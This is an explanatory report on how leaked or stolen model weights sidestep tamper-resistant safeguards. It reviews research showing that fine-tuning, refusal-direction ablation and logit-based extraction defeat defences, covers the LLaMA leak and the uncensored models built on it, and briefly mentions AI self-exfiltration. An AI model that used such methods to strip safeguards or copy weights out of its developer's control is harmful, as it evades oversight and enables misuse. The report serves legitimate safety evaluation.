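# Leaked and stolen model weights as a way around tamper-resistant safeguards

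## Model weights, safeguards and tamper resistance

Tamper-resistant safeguards are protections that a developer builds into an openly released AI model so that they keep working after someone alters the model. An attacker who wants a model without protections can try to remove them or look for another model that never had them, possibly a leaked or stolen one. How much leaks and thefts undermine tamper resistance depends on how developers build language models and how well existing protections work.

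### Weights, checkpoints and the stages of training

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Its weights are the numbers inside that function, and training adjusts them. Most of the models in the experiments described below have between one and eight billion weights. The weights are stored in a large but ordinary file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training.

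Producing a model's weights costs far more than copying them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. They also note that nobody can recall weights once they are public, because hosting sites can delete their own copies but not those on other people's machines.

Training runs in stages, and a checkpoint's behaviour depends on the stage at which the developer saved it. The longest stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text, usually from a large collection of web pages, books and code. The model gains nearly all its abilities at this stage, including whatever it can recall about pathogens or software exploits. A base model is awkward to use because it may respond to a question with more questions. Instruction training corrects this with examples of requests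 and good answers. Refusal training then teaches the model to decline harmful requests, typically by showing it suitable refusals and rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Developers often combine these last two stages, but they can leave out refusal training. This produces a helpful-only model, which follows instructions of any kind. Developers usually keep such models for internal tests.

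Refusal training is built into a model's weights. A closed model, whose weights stay with the developer, also has external safeguards: input and output filters, user monitoring, and account bans. An open-weight model, which anyone may download, comes without these external safeguards, and the developer cannot see how people use it on their own machines.

### Why refusal training comes off so easily

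Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Each fine-tuning step adjusts the weights once in response to a small batch of examples. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, summarise earlier findings that a few steps are enough to remove refusals, as is deleting a small selection of the model's internal units. Large models are vulnerable too. In the *TamperBench* study, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) needed only 64 harmful examples to remove refusals from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The altered model scored 0.93 on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully, specifically and convincingly a model answers harmful requests.

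Refusal training is easy to undo because it leaves the underlying ability in place. Fine-tuning tends to add a thin layer of new behaviour over what the base model already learned, and a little more fine-tuning removes that layer. Companies can even weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on their own harmless documents.

Researchers use "tampering" for any change to a model's weights or internal workings that removes its safeguards. Tampering can take money, data, computing power and skill. Removing ordinary refusal training takes almost none of these, and tamper-resistance research aims to raise the amount required. Qi and colleagues call a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it, or can do so only with much greater difficulty. They compare the problem to the rating of safes. A safe with a TL-15 certificate has withstood an expert with common burglary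 tools for 15 minutes, and the certificate covers only that. A claim of durability likewise needs to specify which attacks the safeguard withstood, with what settings, and for how long.

### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a prominent attempt to build a durable safeguard. TAR repeatedly attacks the model during training and rewards it when the safeguard survives.

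The developer first gives the model an ordinary, removable safeguard. In the main experiments, on knowledge useful for weapons, this safeguard pushes the model's internal processing of hazardous text towards random values. The developer then runs 750 rounds of tamper-resistance training. Each round simulates attacks on the current weights by fine-tuning them for 64 steps on data from several sources. The developer measures how well the safeguard survived in the attacked versions and adjusts the original weights so that it would have survived better. Calculating that adjustment exactly would require tracing the effect of every weight through all 64 steps, so TAR approximates it by treating the attack as a fixed shift of the weights and applying to the original model the correction that the attacked version needs. A separate correction moves the model back towards its normal performance on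 harmless text.

Written as a formula, the developer looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\, \mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}} \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\, \mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ for the simulated attacks, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after one of those attacks. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the attacks. $\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}$ is a set of hazardous texts, and the tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model still handles those texts badly. $\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}$ is a set of ordinary texts, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the model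 has kept its ordinary ability. The constants $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ set the balance between the two losses, and for biology they were 4 and 1 respectively.

The loss that preserves ordinary ability has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,e(x) + d(x)^2\,\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ordinary passages $x$, and $e(x)$ is the model's usual error in predicting the next word of $x$. The distance $d(x)$ measures how far the model's internal activations on $x$ are from what they were before tamper-resistance training.

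The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ matters a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results from rewarding high entropy in the attacked model's predictions than from the more obvious choice of maximizing the attacker's training error. Entropy is high when the model spreads its predictions over many possible next words instead of settling on the right one. When they maximized the training error, it rose sharply in the first steps of an attack and then fell, so the attacker only had to keep training.

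"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested its method, TAR, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that serve as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25 percent. On the biology questions, the unprotected model scored 70.5 percent. The TAR model's score after tampering averaged 35.2 percent across up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, compared with 61.3 percent for the best rival method. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded about 64 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary refusal-trained model.

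The paper reports resistance to hundreds of steps. An earlier version claimed resistance to up to 5,000, and Qi and colleagues set out to check that version.

### What later tests found

Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the official TAR model with the official code. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had recorded two of these attacks as complete failures and one as a partial success. In the reruns, each attack raised the model's score on the biology questions above 60 percent at least once, close to the score of the unprotected model. The best of the five runs is the relevant result because an attacker who fails can try again.

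Qi and colleagues also worked out why some attacks had failed. The first steps of fine-tuning change the TAR model's weights so much that the attacker's training run becomes unstable and fails. If the attacker starts with smaller steps and increases their size over the first 100, the attack succeeds consistently. Tamirisa and colleagues had rejected an earlier choice of loss because of a similar weakness. TAR also damaged the model's usefulness more than the original tests suggested. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent, and it often produced nonsense in response to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Qi and colleagues found similar fragility in a second defence, RepNoise, but they accept that such methods may still make attacks harder in some cases.

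*TamperBench*, the most systematic test of these defences, reached much the same conclusion two years later. Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, as a determined attacker would. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge, since a ruined model is of little use. Every model's safeguards failed, with a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The published TAR model reduced the worst case by 0.12, but it was much less capable even before any tampering, scoring about 0.18 on the general knowledge test compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected model. When the researchers applied TAR afresh to three models, it helped slightly on one and had no effect on the others.

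The only encouraging result was against a weak attack. When the attack was limited to 64 steps and only 2 percent of the training data was harmful, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's post-attack score from 0.56 to 0.07. It did almost nothing against a full-strength attack. Defences of this kind may therefore provide useful protection against careless fine-tuning, but they fall far short of stopping someone who means to remove the safeguard.

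Counting the training steps a safeguard withstands may also be the wrong way to measure its strength, because some attacks require no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines two such attacks. In one, the attacker gives the model malicious standing instructions and writes the opening words of its answer. In the other, the attacker finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and cancels it. The study tested both on three models, including one whose developers had built safety into its pretraining and one with a safeguard meant to make the model self-destruct under harmful fine-tuning. The attacks substantially increased harmful answers despite protections designed with fine-tuning in mind. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) makes the same general point in its title.

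Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* that most existing methods suppress what a model says without blocking the routes through which further training can change it. They applied four such methods to a small model and then fine-tuned it on new facts from the suppressed subject, which it learned in every case. Their own method finds the internal units that respond most to this sort of training and pushes them into a range where training signals barely pass through. They report that it resists better than the older methods, but they were testing their own design, and TAR also looked strong when its designers tested it.

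### Leaving the knowledge out

The other route to a durable safeguard is to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, with 6.9 billion weights each and identical except for their data. A program searched every training document for terms associated with biological threats. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped every document with two or more such terms, about 8 percent of the main collection. In a milder version, a small language model read the flagged documents during the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering with that second check added less than 1 percent to the total computation.

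The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On the harder form of the biology test, where the model cannot compare the possible answers, they did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid the added safeguards but left the filtered models unchanged.

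This is the best evidence to date that a safeguard inside open weights can last, but it has clear limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors and used 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 550 billion the models were trained on. A well-funded group could run a much larger attack. Filtering also removes knowledge without removing the ability to use it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model the relevant scientific abstract, it answered questions about biological threats well. Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's handling of hazardous text, stopped this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. The researchers observe that anyone who can find the right documents could also read them, so the model's help may be worth less in such cases.

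Developers also have to filter data before training begins, so filtering cannot change a model that already exists, whether it is on a public website or on a company's servers.

### What open releases actually use

Developers have taken up some of this work but disclose little about it. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data by August 2025, but none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which introduces software for measuring what open models can do once their safeguards are removed, notes that public disclosures gave no sign of developers running thorough tests of that kind.

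OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are the clearest exception. OpenAI fine-tuned them as an attacker would and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. Bengio and colleagues cite gpt-oss as evidence that major developers are adopting protections for open models, but they list tamper-resistance training, data filtering and defences against manipulative prompts together, without specifying which of these OpenAI used. As of February 2026, there is reasonable evidence that some large developers filter training data, to an unknown extent, and weaker evidence that any major release used TAR-style training. The TAR models that Qi, Hossain and their colleagues tested were versions of Meta's Llama modified by researchers, not Meta's own releases.

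Tamirisa and colleagues disregard any attacker prepared to use a significant fraction of the computing power that went into the original model, because such an attacker could train a model without safeguards instead. The assumption is sensible, but it means that even a much better safeguard protects only up to the effort that the attacker's easiest alternative would take. If that alternative is training a comparable model from scratch, a durable safeguard could be very useful. It would be much less useful if the attacker could get a model of similar ability that needs no tampering, either by downloading one, as was possible with Meta's LLaMA after its weights leaked in 2023, or by stealing an unreleased checkpoint that has no durable safeguard.

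## What counts as a leak or theft of weights

To avoid tampering altogether, an attacker needs a complete set of weights that runs outside the developer's control. Journalists and companies also use "leaked" and "stolen" for internal documents about a model, unauthorised use of an online service, and rival models trained on another company's answers, among other things. Only some of these give the attacker a model to run.

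### How the two terms overlap

A leak makes weights public without the developer's permission, regardless of who first obtained them. A theft is the taking of weights without permission, by an outsider or an insider, whether or not the thief publishes them. A single event can be both, as when someone steals weights and then publishes them.

| | The weights become public | The weights stay private |
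|---|---|---|
| Someone took them without permission | Theft and leak | Theft only |
| The developer had supplied them | Leak only | Neither |

In 2022, an intruder took and published the image model of NovelAI, an online writing service, so this was both a theft and a leak. Meta's LLaMA leaked but was probably not stolen, because Meta had already sent the weights to researchers it approved. If a foreign intelligence service copied a checkpoint and kept it to itself, that would be a theft but not a leak.

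The table doesn't fit the case of an approved researcher who gives a copy of the weights to a colleague who never applied for one. The weights haven't become public, and the researcher was entitled to hold them. It makes most sense to call this a theft, since the developer never agreed to supply the colleague.

A developer usually learns about a public copy of its weights soon after everyone else does, but it may never learn about a private one. Known cases therefore probably undercount thefts in which the thief kept the copy private.

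An inexact copy still counts. People often quantise a model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the file shrinks to a half or a quarter of its size. The model becomes slightly less accurate but still works. An early checkpoint also counts, even if the developer later replaced it with a better one. Part of a model is different, because developers split large models across many files and each layer needs the output of the one before, so someone who has only some of the files cannot run the model.

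### Who makes the first copy

In a gated release, the developer sends the weights to approved recipients who promise not to pass them on. Little besides that promise stops a recipient from posting them, and LLaMA's weights leaked this way. Early-access customers are in a similar position, but they usually have a commercial contract and may be testing an unreleased model. In January 2024, an employee of one such customer posted a Mistral model that became known as Miqu.

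Insiders and outside intruders are the main threats to a checkpoint that the developer hasn't shared with anyone. Insiders need access to the weights for their work but have no permission to take them away. They include the developer's employees and contractors, and arguably staff at the cloud company that stores the weights. An outside intruder has to break in first, perhaps with a stolen password or through a software flaw, and then transfer a very large file out without being stopped.

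Some developers ship a model's weights inside a product without intending to release them. Google's Gemini Nano, for example, runs on people's phones. The developer can encrypt the file, but the device must decrypt the weights to use them, and its owner can then try to read them from memory. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, looked for this weakness in 1,468 mobile apps that contained machine-learning models. They found that 41 percent of the apps did not protect their models at all, and they could extract the models from 66 percent of the apps that did, using fairly simple techniques.

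Those were mostly small models for narrow jobs such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. Specialised hardware can make extraction harder. A model that fits on a phone is also much weaker than the largest models, so an attacker gains less by taking it. The same problem arises on a larger scale when a developer installs a model on a customer's servers. Taking weights from a device in this way is theft under the definition above, even though the attacker owns the device.

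An AI agent with access to its developer's systems could also make the first copy, which researchers call self-exfiltration.

Anyone who gets a complete copy of the weights in one of these ways can run the model without the developer's external safeguards, though the model may still show the effects of any refusal training that checkpoint had received.

### Access to a model without its weights

In April 2026, a small group of people gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies because it was good at finding security flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the incident and attributed it to members of a private online forum who got in on the day Anthropic announced the model.

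According to a longer extract in Slashdot's thread of the same title, one member of the group did contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and already had permission to use some of them, and the group guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. That format had been exposed in a data breach at Mercor, which works with several AI developers on training. The Next Web reported that the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment.

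The Mythos incident, which Fortune covered in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), was neither a leak nor a theft of weights by the definitions used here. As far as anyone has reported, the group could send requests to Mythos but had no copy of it.

The group's members reportedly avoided anything related to cybersecurity and asked for simple websites instead, so that Anthropic would not notice them. They would have had no reason to be so careful if they had been running Mythos on their own computers. An environment set up for evaluation may have fewer filters than the public service, but the developer can still monitor it and shut it down.

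David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the breach was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must have got in already. His first point is plausible and the second is a guess, but both are about use of the model. Employees of a company that uses Mythos through Anthropic's interface never have the weights to copy. Adding customers in this way increases the risk of misuse but, unlike a gated release, does not expose the weights.

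An earlier "leak" of Mythos provided even less. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a badly configured publishing system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including draft blog posts about the model. Readers learned that Mythos existed and that Anthropic thought it unusually good at cyberattacks, but they got neither access to the model nor its weights. Such information can still help an intruder, as the Mercor breach did a few weeks later.

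### Models trained on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. It alleged that they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

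In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies, and OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to the list of targets. They put the total at billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024, and thought the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers that hid where the requests came from, and spread the requests over many accounts to avoid usage limits. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that by mid-2026, Z.AI had used billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its own models' step-by-step reasoning.

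These allegations come from an injured competitor and its government. Anthropic and the agencies accept that distillation itself is a legitimate technique, and Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for Fortune, placed the case in a long-running debate about where normal industry practice becomes fraud. That debate matters for trade policy and contract law, but even if every allegation is true, a distilled model is not a copy of the original.

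A company that distills another model adjusts the weights of its own model, which often has a different design, and the process doesn't reveal the original's weights. The new model learns from the answers its developer collected, so it may reproduce the original's style of reasoning about software but lack much of what the original knows about subjects nobody asked about. DeepSeek has said it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even if DeepSeek had taken all the billions of tokens in the agencies' estimate, they would probably have been a small part of that total, though possibly an especially useful one.

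The original developer's safeguards also work while a distiller is collecting answers. If Claude refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the distiller has only the refusal to train on. The agencies suggest further countermeasures, such as varying the answers given to suspected distillers or quietly sending their requests to a weaker model. None of this would hinder someone who had the weights, because they could remove the refusals and question the model for as long as they liked.

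A company that distils Claude gets weights it can run without Anthropic's filters, but they belong to a different model. The company decides what refusal training that model gets and whether to publish it. DeepSeek published V3 and R1, both of which the agencies say drew on American models. For an attacker looking for an alternative to a tamper-resistant model, such releases are like any other competing open-weight model. Distillation may have made them more capable, but the attacker can download them legally, without a leak.

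### Recovering part of a model through its interface

An attacker can recover some of a model's actual weights without breaking into anything. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this to models that OpenAI offered only as a paid service.

Their attack works on the last layer of the model. At that point, the model has reduced the text so far to a list of $h$ internal numbers, where $h$ is typically a few thousand. It multiplies them by a large table of weights to get a score for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary:

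$$z = W g$$

Here $g$ is the list of internal numbers, $W$ is the table of weights, and $z$ is the list of scores. A vocabulary often has 50,000 entries or more, so $z$ is much longer than $g$. However long it is, $z$ is always some mixture of the $h$ columns of $W$. An attacker who collects the scores for more than $h$ different prompts can therefore calculate how many of those lists are independent of one another, and that number is $h$. The same calculation produces an estimate of the table itself:

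$$\hat{W} = W A$$

The unknown $h \times h$ matrix $A$ mixes the columns of $W$, so the attacker recovers the table only up to this mixing.

OpenAI's interface gave the probabilities of only the few most likely words, but it also let customers raise the score of any word. The researchers used this feature to push different words to the top and reconstructed the full list of scores from the results. For less than $20, they recovered the final table, apart from the scrambling, for two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that $h$ was 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. They also found $h$ for the more recent GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final table would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack.

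This is a loss of confidential information, but the table is a very small part of a model. In the largest version of GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI has published, it would contain about 620 million of the 175 billion weights, or roughly a third of one percent. The developer still holds all the other layers, which read the text and produce $g$. Without them, the attacker has no internal numbers to multiply and cannot generate text. The researchers did not find a way to extend the attack to earlier layers. Because the attack does not yield a runnable model, it gives the attacker no way around the developer's external safeguards.

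### False leaks and how to authenticate a copy

Some supposed leaks contain no model. By early November 2026, an anonymous upload was attracting attention on Hugging Face, a website where developers share model files. Its uploader, burner22, claimed in *numbat* that it was an unfinished checkpoint of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model, with about 14 trillion weights in 772 files. It was supposedly a base model from late in pretraining, with no refusal training. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 presented the leak as fact in the headline of *Anthropic 14万亿参数神级模型泄露！6个月内杀死视频、图像模型* (2026), but acknowledged further down that nobody had independently verified the weights.

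The uploader's evidence is poor. "Numbat" had appeared as a codename in source code that leaked from Anthropic in March, but by November anyone could have known that and borrowed the name. The uploader also argued that the design matched what people would expect of such a model, but a competent forger would have made sure of that. Finally, the uploader argued that the files were consistent with one another and that the numbers in them followed the rules of their storage format, but a program can produce such files without training a model.

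The size of an upload also proves little. Another upload, *vacuum-16t*, is a "model" of 16.5 trillion weights, all of them zero. Its creator made it to show that Hugging Face counts weights from the descriptions at the start of each file, without reading the contents. The files had a nominal size of 8.25 terabytes, but because every block was identical, the creator had to send less than one megabyte. Uploading random numbers would take far more bandwidth but would still cost almost nothing compared with training a model.

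The most direct way to authenticate suspected leaked weights is to have the developer confirm them, since it can compare the file with its own records. Mistral's chief executive, for example, confirmed the origin of Miqu. But a developer may prefer to say nothing, and it has reason to deny a damaging leak. An exact comparison can also fail if someone has quantised the weights or converted them to another format, though the developer could still check whether the values are close to its own.

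Outsiders can start checking a supposed leak by running the model on ordinary text. If it predicts the next word much better than chance, somebody must have trained it. It could still be an existing open-weight model under a new name, which researchers can check by comparing its weights with those of published models. Asking the model who made it doesn't help, because a model trained on Claude's answers may identify itself as Claude.

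Comparing the suspected leak with the developer's own service gives much stronger evidence. A tester can give both models the same prompts and compare the probabilities they assign to each possible next word. Close agreement across thousands of prompts would be very hard to fake without the weights. The mathematics behind Carlini and colleagues' attack provides another test. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) points out that the lists of scores a model can produce differ from model to model and so act as a signature. If scores from the developer's service fit the final table in the leaked file, the two models almost certainly share that layer. Both tests need an interface that reveals enough about the probabilities, and companies have restricted what theirs reveal.

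An unreleased checkpoint is harder to authenticate because the public has no service to compare it with. Even running the Numbat files would have been difficult. The uploader said that just holding the weights would take about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 processors.

The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reported in *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới* that Numbat was fake because the numbers in its files could be regenerated from the file names, and were therefore probably random. The article does not identify who discovered this, so it is weaker evidence than a documented technical analysis. But anyone with the files can easily test the claim, and it would be decisive if correct, since nobody could calculate a trained model's weights from its file names. The upload is probably fake, in which case the people who downloaded it have no model to run, with or without safeguards. They may also have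 taken a risk, because one of the suggested ways of loading Numbat runs the anonymous uploader's code on the user's computer.

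## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

The leak of Meta's LLaMA is the best-documented leak of a large language model. Takedown notices, news reports and an account by one of the people who spread the files record much of what happened. The files were genuine, and people were running them at home within days. The case is also directly relevant to safeguards, because LLaMA had almost none.

### The gated release

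Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of four language models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta invited applications for access from industry research laboratories and from people affiliated with academic, government and civil society organisations. It promised to consider each application individually and chose a noncommercial licence to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

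According to the instructions in Meta's code repository, *LLaMA*, applicants filled in a Google form. Meta emailed approved applicants a download link, which they pasted into a short script that fetched the files.

Meta wanted outside researchers to study problems such as bias and false statements, which is difficult without the weights. BigDATAwire's *Meta Releases LLaMA Foundation Language Models to Researchers* (2023) quotes a Facebook post in which Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was "committed to this open model of research". *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 13-billion-weight model could run on a single graphics processor and beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests, although GPT-3 had more than ten times as many weights. This made LLaMA equally attractive to researchers with small budgets and to hobbyists whom Meta had not invited to use it.

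### How the weights got out

About a week after the announcement, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the weights on the technology board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, without a central host. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that the post appeared in a thread for people who role-played with chatbots, and that it offered the smallest and largest models.

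Sources disagree slightly about the date of the leak. Analytics India Magazine puts the post at about 9:45 on Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* puts it on Friday. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* gives 3 March, as does a report by The Verge that a forum user copied to Future Timeline. Time zones don't explain the difference, because Thursday evening in India is still Thursday in Europe and America. Analytics India Magazine's precise time suggests that someone had looked at the post itself, while the other outlets may have dated the leak from when it spread. Most accounts use 3 March.

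A user then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can propose changes to a public project. The stated reason was to "save bandwidth". The proposal included Meta's application form, apparently as a joke about the approval process.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, described what happened next in an interview with The Verge on 6 March, and posted the transcript on GitHub as shawwn. He was downloading the torrent, which he expected to take more than 16 hours, when he found the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker among the files. The leaker had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked and was much faster than the torrent, so Presser shared it publicly. Meta shut it off within two hours. It took Presser ninety minutes to set up a replacement by copying the files to a hosting service that didn't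 charge for downloads and updating his download script to use it. More than 140,000 people saw his announcement, and he assumed that thousands of them had downloaded the models.

Presser doubted that the leaker worked at Meta and thought an approved applicant was more likely. He also thought Meta could identify the person by checking the link against its records. Analytics India Magazine also reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files, probably the same link. Meta does not seem to have announced whether it identified the leaker. The personal link did not deter the leaker, though such links may deter other recipients.

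### Meta's response

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*).

Meta also asked hosting sites to remove copies. A Hugging Face staff member, osanseviero, announced in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had asked for a page distributing the model to be removed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights. On 20 March, a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about Presser's repository, which contained his download script. Other users had copied the repository, and the contractor claimed that all or most of these copies also infringed Meta's copyright. GitHub acted against 403 repositories, according to its published copy of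 the complaint, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023).

The complaints removed convenient copies from two popular sites and probably discouraged cautious users. They did not affect the torrent, and the GitHub complaint came more than two weeks after the leak. That complaint was also open to legal challenge, because it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that a user can contest a complaint and GitHub will restore the content after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues.

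### What the files contained

The leaked files were base models, which Meta had trained only to predict text. Touvron and colleagues trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, mostly from web pages, with some code, books, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers. They filtered the web pages for duplicates, language and quality, but mention no filter for dangerous subjects and no refusal training. In one experiment, they trained a version of the largest model to follow instructions, but Meta distributed only the base models. Anyone who downloaded LLaMA therefore had no refusals or tamper resistance to overcome.

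Meta had measured some of the models' faults without correcting them. Touvron and colleagues gave each model about 100,000 opening phrases to complete and used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of the completions from 0 to 1. The largest model averaged 0.128, compared with 0.106 for the smallest. When the researchers told the largest model to complete the sentences in a polite, respectful and unbiased way, its score rose to 0.141. They acknowledged that such tests were not enough to fully understand the risks.

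Presser called LLaMA a "completion engine" and advised people to give it text to continue, such as "Simply put, the theory of relativity is", instead of asking it questions. Many early users treated it like ChatGPT and were disappointed. One asked about the meaning of life and got a rambling answer that included "I'm not really a party girl". Presser blamed some of the bad results on Meta's default settings, which made word choice too random and did nothing to discourage repetition. After changing them, he thought LLaMA was close to GPT-3.

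Completing text is enough for some kinds of misuse. In one example, Touvron and colleagues gave the largest model a sentence claiming that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had released a rap album, and it wrote a long, enthusiastic review with invented lyrics. Someone who wants spam, fake reviews or propaganda needs little more than that. U.S. senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later complained to Meta that LLaMA would write a message in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

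LLaMA was much less useful for difficult work. The largest model solved 23.7 percent of the problems in a standard programming test at the first attempt. It gave truthful answers to 57 percent of the questions in a test of common misconceptions. It would have been a poor assistant for writing malware, or for any task in which the user couldn't recognise its mistakes.

CyberScoop suggested that adapting LLaMA for harmful tasks would take a fair amount of technical skill, but later in the same article it described getting instructions for explosives or malware out of the model as "merely a question of fine-tuning". Fine-tuning could not give LLaMA abilities it lacked, but it soon made the model much easier to use.

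### What people built on the weights

The first task was to make LLaMA run on ordinary computers. As released, even the smallest model needed close to 30 gigabytes of graphics memory. Within days, people had quantised it to fit on a consumer graphics card, and one researcher got it to produce several words a second without one. *Runaway LLaMA*, an early article on the leak, reports that the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-weight model on a laptop. On 10 March, Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running LLaMA on ordinary machines. By early April, Justine (2023) and other contributors had made it load the models faster.

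LLaMA still had to be taught to follow instructions. On 6 March, Presser guessed that it would take up to two years for someone to turn it into a personal version of ChatGPT. About a week later, researchers at Stanford University had a rough version, which they called Alpaca. They had fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model, and they put the total cost below $600. They held back Alpaca's weights while they talked to Meta, and soon withdrew their public demonstration, but they had published the method, so anyone with the leaked LLaMA weights could repeat it.

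Vicuna, another chatbot based on LLaMA, followed at the end of March. Its developers trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT. In April, *LLaVA* (Willison, 2023) described a system that combined Vicuna with a model for interpreting images.

Alpaca and Vicuna refused some requests because they were trained on answers from OpenAI's models, which sometimes refused. Other developers could avoid this by changing the training data. In May 2023, Eric Hartford took the training examples for WizardLM, another LLaMA-based chatbot, deleted the answers that contained refusals or moralising, and trained LLaMA on the rest. The result, WizardLM-Uncensored, was close to a helpful-only model. Because Hartford started from the base model, he had no safeguard to tamper with, and he could have done the same even if WizardLM's refusals had been very hard to remove.

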